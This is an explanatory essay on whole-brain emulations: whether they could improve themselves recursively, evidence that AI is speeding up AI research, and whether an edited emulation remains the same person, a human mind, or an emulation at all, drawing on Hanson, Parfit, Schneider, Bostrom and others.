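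Hanson also thinks emulations could get most of the benefits of cooperation from property, contracts and trade. Before it is copied, an emulation could agree that each copy will end when it can no longer pay for its hardware. This is a reasonable answer for ordinary business, but it depends on courts that can enforce the agreements. Shulman's case is strongest where enforcement would be difficult, as with the illegal copying of a valuable mind.

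Keeping a superorganism loyal would make it harder to improve. Shulman proposes that the group delete each copy after a short time and start another from the same saved state, so that its members' values don't drift apart. To improve, the group would have to replace that saved state now and then. If its tests miss a flaw in the new version, every member will have that flaw.

Competition could make such mistakes more likely. Shulman warns that if a small advantage in productivity lets one group outbid all the others for hardware, groups may feel forced to adopt edits that carry some risk of insanity or changed values. Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion is that people, or the minds they create, will choose not to continue. An emulation might well refuse to create a successor that does not share its values, but this would end the process only if its competitors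 also refused.

### Hanson's alternative: growth by copying

Hanson agrees that people could copy emulations and run them fast, but doubts that this would lead to much better minds. In his summary of *The Age of Em*, he writes that "Design complexity limits changes to em minds" ("em" is his word for an emulation). He expects an early burst of exploration to find a number of useful changes, and later ones to come slowly and perhaps add little value.

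The 2016 review of the book puts Hanson's limit at a doubling of IQ, which is compatible with quite a high r. For an emulation with an IQ of 100, doubling means a total gain of 100 points. If the first round gained 10 points, r would be 0.9. If it gained only 3, about as much as methylphenidate seems to provide, r would be 0.97. Hanson's limit therefore allows a long series of improvements, as long as they eventually run out. But the figure is a judgement rather than a measurement, and evidence from people and animals can't distinguish an r of 0.97 from an r of 1.

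Hanson nonetheless expects an economy of emulations to double every few weeks. Factories today can build machines quickly, but it takes decades to raise and train the people who work with them. Once workers are software, building more computers allows more workers to run, so labour can grow as fast as equipment. At one doubling every three weeks, the economy would grow more than 100,000-fold in a year without anyone becoming cleverer. Because so much of this growth comes from adding workers and equipment, Hanson writes that "innovation matters less to ems than to us", though he thinks it would still matter greatly.

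More copies would also mean more researchers. Hanson expects diminishing returns from adding researchers and argues that most innovation comes from outside formal research. He therefore doubts that one laboratory of emulated scientists would get far ahead of everyone else.

The weakest part of Hanson's case is how long it requires brains to remain poorly understood. His rough extrapolation from earlier eras suggests that the age of emulations would last only a year or two of clock time, but he expects a typical emulation to run a thousand times faster than a person. An emulated neuroscientist could then study the brain for one or two thousand subjective years. Hanson assumes that human-level intelligence would stay hard to understand for that long, which the reviewer considers one of the book's most uncertain assumptions. It would be easier to defend if emulations ran at only five times human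 speed, since they would then have only five to ten subjective years.

### Designed AI as the engineer

Hanson also assumed that designed AI would be less than halfway to human-level ability when the first emulations arrived, which now looks very unlikely. Designed AI already speeds up research at the companies that develop it, while nobody has yet emulated even a fly's brain. The first emulations will probably arrive after human-level AI.

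If Yudkowsky is right that a capable enough AI could manage the dependencies between a brain's parts, emulations would not have to improve themselves. The AI could continue to improve them even if r were well below 1 for emulations working alone, because its ability would not depend on theirs.

The closest thing to a measurement of r also comes from designed AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week investigation at the AI company Anthropic by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. On those estimates, the pace would have risen only about 1.2-fold without that help. If a round is a fixed period of time, r is above 1 when gains grow from one period to the next.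 *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that METR saw no strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Still, the finding makes it harder to argue that recursive improvement must slow to a stop in every kind of mind.

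Evidence about whether AI systems can improve themselves recursively applies much less to emulations. AI developers can change a model's design, retrain it from scratch, and check many of the results within hours. Engineers working on an emulation would have to preserve an existing adult mind, and might need to run it for years of subjective time to learn whether an edit had damaged it.

Companies might also have little economic reason to pursue recursive improvement with emulations. If a leading AI model needs 8 to 16 chips, the roughly 20,000 chips that one emulation might need could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of the model. Companies that wanted better researchers would probably improve the AI instead, unless governments restricted designed AI but allowed emulations. An AI that could work out how a human brain functions could very likely improve its own design more easily.

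People might still want such help for themselves. An emulated mathematician might want to understand a proof that an AI had found, even though the AI could do the mathematics for less. But if only the AI understood the edits this required, the mathematician would have to trust it to leave everything else unchanged. Testing the edits on copies of the mathematician would give some protection, as it would if a human engineer had made them, but the tests could miss a slow change in what the mathematician cared about.

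## When an improved emulation becomes something else

Improving an emulation could turn it into a different person, give it a mind unlike any human's, or alter so much of the program that it no longer counts as an emulation. Any of these can happen without the others.

If engineers slowly overwrite an emulated chemist's memories and character with those of a violinist, the result has an ordinary human mind, but the chemist is gone. If the chemist instead keeps every memory and gains a bat's sense of echolocation and the ability to follow fifty conversations at once, the result may be the same person with a mind no human has ever had. A neural network trained to talk and act like the chemist is not an emulation, because it does not reproduce the chemist's brain, though some people would say that it is the chemist.

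Philosophers disagree about whether even an unmodified emulation would be the person whose brain it copies. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) cites a 2009 survey that asked 931 philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and rebuilds it elsewhere from new matter. About 38% leaned towards saying that the person survives, and 31% that the person dies. Even if an unmodified emulation is the original person, it may not be the same person after engineers have improved it.

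### Memories, intentions and character

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) explains survival in terms of direct psychological connections. Someone has such a connection to their past if they remember an experience, carry out an earlier intention, or still have the same belief, desire or character trait. Connectedness comes in degrees, and Parfit calls it strong if the number of connections from one day to the next is at least half the usual number for nearly everyone. Continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness.

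In 1785, the philosopher Thomas Reid imagined an officer who remembers being flogged as a boy and later becomes a general. The general remembers being the officer but has forgotten the flogging. If memory alone made someone the same person, the general would be the officer and the officer would be the boy, but the general would not be the boy, which is impossible. Continuity avoids this contradiction because the chain from boy to general is unbroken.

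Parfit adds that the continuity must have the right kind of cause. On the narrowest version, only normal causes count, and radical, unwanted changes of character that result from "direct tampering with the brain" break the continuity. Every edit to an emulation is direct tampering, so whether a radical edit breaks the continuity would depend largely on whether the person wanted it. Wider versions accept any reliable cause, which fits better with the assumption that an emulation can be the original person, since scanning a brain and running the result as a program is not a normal cause either.

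The chain must also not branch. Editing a running emulation produces one chain, but making 1,000 variants and keeping the best produces 1,000 chains, and the variants can't all be the original person because they are different from each other. The same final program might therefore be the original person if engineers produced it by direct editing, but not if they found it by copying and testing. Parfit thinks a difference like this can't matter much. In his view, people who care about survival should care about the psychological connections themselves, which the program has either way.

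### Small steps and large differences

Parfit tested these ideas on three imaginary ranges of operations, summarised in Pomona College's *Parfit’s combined spectrum*. In the first range, each operation changes slightly more of a person's psychology than the one before. In the second, each replaces slightly more of the body. When people consider either range by itself, they tend to think the person would survive even the most extreme operation. The third range, the Combined Spectrum, changes mind and body together. Its most extreme operation produces someone with the mind and body of the film star Greta Garbo. The original person has clearly not survived, because nothing of them is left.

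Yet it is hard to believe that someone would survive a 41% replacement and die in a 42% one. Parfit concludes that in the middle of the range there may be no answer to whether the person survives. He compares this to a club that stops meeting, whose members start one with the same name and rules years later. If the rules don't settle whether it is the same club, someone who knows everything about the meetings has nothing more to discover. Similarly, even if engineers knew every change to an emulation and every memory it had kept, there might be no further fact about whether it was still the same person.

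Chalmers is more optimistic about gradual change. He imagines replacing 1% of a brain each month with silicon circuits that work exactly as the old parts did. He finds it very plausible that the person survives all 100 months, particularly if they stay conscious throughout. He thinks a person can also survive enhancement that results in a wholly different architecture, if engineers overhaul the mind one component at a time with reasonable psychological continuity at each stage.

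The argument is weaker for enhancement than for replacement. After 100 months with silicon parts that work identically, the person thinks as before. Enhancements change how the person thinks, and a long series of them could produce someone as different from the original as Garbo. Continuity would still hold, but connectedness, which Parfit considers more important, can almost disappear. The table shows what share of the original connections would remain if every change preserved the same percentage of them.

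| Preserved by each change | Left after 100 changes | Left after 1,000 changes |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.5% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% |

Ordinary life weakens the psychological connections between a person's earlier and later selves. Most people, for example, remember little of any particular day twenty years ago. A long series of edits to an emulation could weaken these connections much faster.

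A sudden change isn't necessarily worse than a slow one. If someone can survive as an emulation after a scan that destroys their brain, they can survive having their whole brain replaced at once. By the same reasoning, whether they survive an edit depends on how much of their psychology it preserves, not on how quickly it happens. Slow change still has a practical advantage, because the person can get used to each edit before deciding on the next.

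### Schneider's doubts

The philosopher Susan Schneider (2008), in *Future Minds*, argues that people who want to enhance themselves first need to know which of their properties are essential to them. If they lose one, they cease to exist, and the enhanced mind belongs to someone else. Schneider thinks that if a person is a psychological pattern, routine repair of cells is clearly harmless, while erasing someone's memories of childhood clearly removes something essential. Erasing memories of a bad relationship, adding a chip for working memory and gaining a new sense are harder to judge. Schneider warns that enhancing oneself to superintelligence may be an "alluring path to suicide", because it would probably involve many such unclear cases.

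Schneider suggests that changes that mimic how the brain naturally changes should be safe. This would favour teaching an emulation over editing it, and slowing its forgetting over giving it an engineered memory.

Experiments can't settle whether an improved emulation is still the same person. *Could You Merge With AI?* (Turner and Schneider, 2020) points out that a copy of someone would have that person's memories and would probably believe it was that person, whether or not it was right. The same would be true of most edited emulations. The paper therefore recommends "metaphysical humility", which means being cautious about any claim that people would survive drastic changes to their brains.

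How cautious someone should be about accepting a large edit depends on whether there is a hidden fact about whether they would survive it. If there is, they are risking death. If Parfit is right that there isn't, they are choosing how much of their present psychology to give up. That is still a serious decision, but they can make it with full knowledge of what will happen.

### Whether the mind is still human

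If being human means belonging to a biological species, no emulation is human, however accurate. But an emulation could still have a human kind of mind, depending on whether its abilities and motives are within the range found in people and whether people could understand what it cares about.

In *Humanity's End*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar (2010) argues that the value of some experiences depends on the species of whoever has them, and that this gives people a strong reason to remain human. An emulated pianist, for example, might love playing duets with an old friend. If engineers greatly increased the pianist's musical ability, the duets might become as dull as playing with a toddler. The pianist might enjoy the new music more, but before the change has a reason to want to keep the duets.

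Agar objects to radical enhancement, which takes abilities far beyond what people can currently achieve, but not to all enhancement. Bronstein (2010), in *Book review*, notes that Agar had earlier defended letting parents enhance their future children, as long as this enriched the children's life plans. Agar also warns that the most dramatic ways to enhance thinking could kill us, and that radically enhanced people might tyrannise everyone else.

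The pianist's case shows that radical enhancement can take away something valuable, but not that the loss is always too great. The pianist might be willing to give up the duets to compose, or might be able to keep both by using the extra ability only when alone.

Bostrom (2008) argues in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* that becoming posthuman could be very good for most people. He calls someone posthuman if their healthspan, cognition or emotional capacity greatly exceeds the maximum that any current human could reach without new technology. An unedited emulation that stayed healthy and productive for three subjective centuries would meet this definition through its healthspan alone, though its mind might still be entirely human.

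Bostrom's main argument is that people already place a very high value on better health, thinking and emotional capacity, so wanting more than the human maximum only extends values they already hold. He answers the objection that such large changes would destroy a person's identity by comparing them to growing up. Adults have vastly greater mental abilities than infants and have lost most of their memories of infancy. If growing up destroys identity, then losing one's identity is not always bad, since nobody thinks children should stay children. If it doesn't, then enhancement that changes people no more than growing up did shouldn't destroy identity either.

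He thinks the case for survival is strongest if the changes are gradual, add abilities without removing any, and are the person's own free and competent choice. The person should also keep old memories, many basic desires and many relationships, still be able to use the old abilities, and be able to see the changes as part of their life story. If an employer deleted an emulation's sense of smell to save money, the change would fail several of these conditions.

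The comparison with growing up answers an objection, but it doesn't show that enhancement is good. Children grow up among adults, who can tell them what adulthood is like and keep them company once they reach it. The first radically enhanced emulation would have nobody to ask and perhaps no equals to talk to. Bostrom also accepts that becoming posthuman would be bad for some people, such as a man whose deepest commitment is to a wife who strongly opposes the change.

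### The reversal test

In 2006 Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a test for whether people oppose a change only because they are used to how things are. They would ask someone who thinks increasing something would be bad whether reducing it would be good. If the person rejects both, they should explain why the present amount is best. For example, someone who objects to making an emulation's memory 10% better probably wouldn't want it 10% worse. The current level might be exactly right, but without some explanation that would be a surprising coincidence.

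They also proposed a double reversal test. Suppose a fault is about to weaken an emulation's memory, so engineers add a permanent correction that keeps it normal. Years later they repair the fault, and the correction now makes the emulation's memory better than it was originally. If removing the correction then would be wrong, it is hard to see why adding it would have been wrong had there been no fault.

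One reply is that evolutionary tradeoffs often supply the explanation, and Bostrom and Ord accept that they can.

Another reply is that wanting to keep what one has can be reasonable. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that people have reason to preserve particular valuable things, even when something slightly better could replace them. Few parents would exchange their child for a more talented one. In 2015 Jacob Nebel argued that if Cohen is right, some preference for the status quo is rational. An emulated person could then reasonably want to remain somewhat forgetful and sentimental because that is who they are.

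The reversal test also works best for small changes to one trait at a time. Even if a slightly better memory would be good for someone, it doesn't follow that a memory ten times better would be. The test is therefore a good answer to people who reject every enhancement, but it doesn't refute Agar, who objects only to radical ones.

### Emulations and brain-inspired machines

The online discussion *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?* proposes that an emulation stops being an emulation and becomes a "neuromorphic" entity, a machine only inspired by the brain, once engineers have changed it enough. They could do this by altering what it finds pleasant, removing parts of its brain or connecting it to other software by very fast links. The main contributor expects this to happen quickly because employers would want more output, more focus and fewer ethical obligations to their workers.

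The prediction of speed assumes that useful changes would be easy to find, which is far from certain. But some changes would clearly turn an emulation into something else, because an emulation has to behave as a particular brain would.

The amount of change is a poor guide to when an improved emulation becomes something else. Learning Japanese changes many of an emulation's synapses, but the program remains as accurate an emulation as before, because the same lessons would have changed the original brain in much the same way. Strengthening one type of receptor by 10% changes only a single number, but it makes the program do things that the original brain would not have done.

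There is no natural point at which such edits turn an emulation into a brain-inspired machine. A practical test is whether knowing the original person still helps predict what the program will do. If a bank runs an emulation of an accountant who was honest for thirty years, that record is good evidence about the emulation. It is weaker evidence after engineers have altered the emulation's motives, and the bank would then have to test the program like any other new software.

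An employer could benefit from calling a heavily edited worker a machine. But the label doesn't affect whether the worker can suffer, so it shouldn't determine how anyone treats the worker.

### Imitating an emulation with a smaller network

Engineers might also train an artificial neural network to imitate an emulation, since the network could need much less computation. Joseph Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that about 10^15 calculations per second are probably enough to match the human brain's abilities, given the right software. One estimate for a detailed emulation is 6 × 10^17, about 600 times more. Nobody knows how much of that difference a network could save while still imitating one particular person faithfully.

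How closely the result resembles an emulation depends on the training data. Training a separate network to reproduce the activity of each brain region keeps some of the brain's organisation, but a single network trained only on what the emulation says and does is a simulation, like a language model trained on someone's diary.

Behaviour reveals a mind's contents very slowly. Christophe Coupé and colleagues found in 2019 that people convey about 39 bits per second when they speak, whatever their language. At that rate, someone would need to talk nonstop for about 260,000 years to convey 40 terabytes, the low estimate of what a human brain's synapses can store. A good imitation wouldn't need all that information, but some of what it lacked would be memories and habits that mattered to the person.

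Imitating how someone changes would be harder still. A network might learn to predict an emulation's next few seconds quite well. But to learn how the emulation's beliefs would develop over ten years, it would probably need examples spanning ten years, and somebody would have to live through those years to produce them.

A compressed imitation might also lack consciousness. Chalmers argues that an accurate upload would be conscious because it has the same causal organisation as the brain. That argument does not apply to a network that produces the same behaviour through a different causal organisation. Such a network might still be conscious, but its ability to talk like a conscious person would be poor evidence that it is.

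### Six cases

The table applies all three questions to six possible changes, on the assumption that each of them works as intended.

| Change | Same person? | Human kind of mind? | Still an emulation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousandfold speed-up | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Doubled memory | Yes, if old memories survive | Probably | Mostly |
| Permanently raised mood | Probably, if values survive | Yes | Mostly |
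| Doubled cortex | Probably, at least at first | Unknown | Only partly |
| Replaced part | Depends on the part | Depends on the part | A hybrid |
| A thousand small changes | Possibly no answer | Depends on their direction | Probably not |

A sped-up emulation goes through the same mental states in the same order. Years of waiting for slower people to reply might change its character, but they would change the original brain too.

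Better memory adds connections to the past, so on Parfit's view it should make someone's survival more secure. People with highly superior autobiographical memory remember far more of their lives than most people do and still have ordinary human minds. Turner and Schneider describe a possible exception, based on some philosophers' view that being the same person also requires actively understanding one's life as a story. A device that selected someone's memories and composed the story for them might weaken that understanding, even while helping them remember more.

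Making an emulation more cheerful could be a very small edit, and the result would plainly be human, since some people are naturally cheerful. But mood affects what people want. Suppose an emulated widow accepts a brighter mood and soon stops visiting her husband's grave. If she still loves him and missing a visit just hurts her less, she has changed much as people do when they recover from grief. But if she no longer sees why he mattered, the edit has removed something more important than many larger edits would.

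Doubling an emulation's cortex would not break any of the psychological connections to its past that Parfit counts, because he counts how many hold, not what share of the mind they make up. The new cortex would start with nothing learned, and the person might notice little at first. Decades later, they might do most of their thinking with it. No human has had such a brain, so we have no basis for saying whether its mind would be of a human kind. The added half would not emulate anything, because no scanned brain contained it.

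In 1953 a surgeon removed most of the hippocampus on both sides of Henry Molaison's brain. Molaison could form almost no new lasting memories of events, but he remained recognisably the same man. If people can survive losing this part, they can presumably survive having it replaced. An engineered hippocampus that did the same job by different rules would simulate that part of the brain within an emulation of the rest. Replacing the systems that determine what someone enjoys and fears could do far more to make them a different person.

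In *The Future of the Mind*, Schneider imagines someone who adds one enhancement after another for years, and asks, "At what point will you even be you?" After a thousand changes that each preserved 99.9% of the person's connections, the final version would have about as much in common with the first as many people have with themselves decades ago. If each change preserved only 99%, almost none of the original connections would remain. The losses would be the same even if the person approved every change.

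### Whether consent at every step is enough

Someone can approve a series of changes one at a time and end up with a result they would have refused at the start. Suppose an emulated lawyer cares equally about work and family, and each upgrade makes the lawyer slightly better at law but reduces the importance of family by 2%. After 35 upgrades, family matters about half as much as it did, and after 114 it matters a tenth as much. The lawyer judges each later upgrade by values that the earlier ones have already changed.

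Moving abroad, changing careers or converting to a religion also often changes what people care about, and Bostrom argues that we shouldn't hold changes made by technology to a stricter standard. But edits can influence consent more directly than most life events do. An edit that makes someone more cheerful or trusting may also make them more likely to accept the next one, and a company that sells upgrades could offer that edit first.

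Employers could also make upgrades hard to refuse. An emulation that turns one down might lose its job, and without wages it might be unable to pay for the hardware that runs it.

Even a free choice may be poorly informed. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in 2014 that some experiences, such as becoming a parent, change what people value in ways they can't imagine beforehand, so they can't choose by predicting how much they will like the result. Engineers could partly solve this problem for an emulation by making a copy, giving it all the planned changes and letting the original talk to it. The copy would probably say it was happy even if its values had changed for the worse, so the original would learn more by asking what the copy no longer cared about.

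Another safeguard would be to save the first version and let it veto later changes. This would protect the original values, but it would also give lasting power to someone with much less experience. It would be like having a person's twenty-year-old self run their life at sixty, which few people would want.

Parfit (1973) argues in *Later selves and moral principles* that past commitments become less binding as connectedness weakens. This is a reason to let the first version's veto weaken over time, but it also weakens the first version's consent. If the lawyer after 1,000 upgrades is too loosely connected to the first lawyer to be bound by old promises, the first lawyer's agreement can't justify everything the upgrades have done.

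Consent would mean more if people approved the intended direction of a series of changes as well as each step, and if they decided on changes to their motives separately from changes to their abilities. Turner and Schneider propose that regulators require sellers to tell customers about the dispute over personal identity. They compare this to the counselling that many American medical centres require before genetic tests.

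### What could remain human

A program that is no longer an emulation could still contain much human design. Hanson (2016), in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, expects engineers to look mainly for small changes that make emulations more productive in their existing jobs and social relations. Minds, jobs and relations would then change together gradually. As engineers got better at separating useful parts of emulated brains, they would probably build similar parts into other software.

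*Ems Give Longer Human Legacy*, a post on Hanson's blog, compares human minds to an established software framework. An older Microsoft engineer in 1990 who wanted to influence the software of 2016 should have hoped that Microsoft would stay dominant, because programmers who move to a new framework tend to redesign things from scratch. A young engineer should have hoped for the opposite, because they could more easily switch to a new framework and help build it. Most people today are in the older engineer's position, since their minds belong to the established framework. Features of the human mind should last longer if emulations replace human workers than if ordinary software does.

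One reader asked what lasting influence horses had on transport, since they came between walking and cars. Someone replied that horses' needs were so close to people's that little had to change to accommodate them. By the same reasoning, a society of emulations could keep many human arrangements at first, but the comparison doesn't show how many would survive once most workers were something else.

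Hanson's argument also depends on emulations arriving before ordinary software can do most human jobs, which now looks very unlikely. If designed AI comes first, emulations will enter an economy that has already adapted to it, and there will be less reason to keep their successors similar to humans.

Even if Hanson is right, the features that help with work are the most likely to last. Successors to emulations might keep human eyesight, language and planning but lose boredom and grief, a choice the people they came from might not have made.
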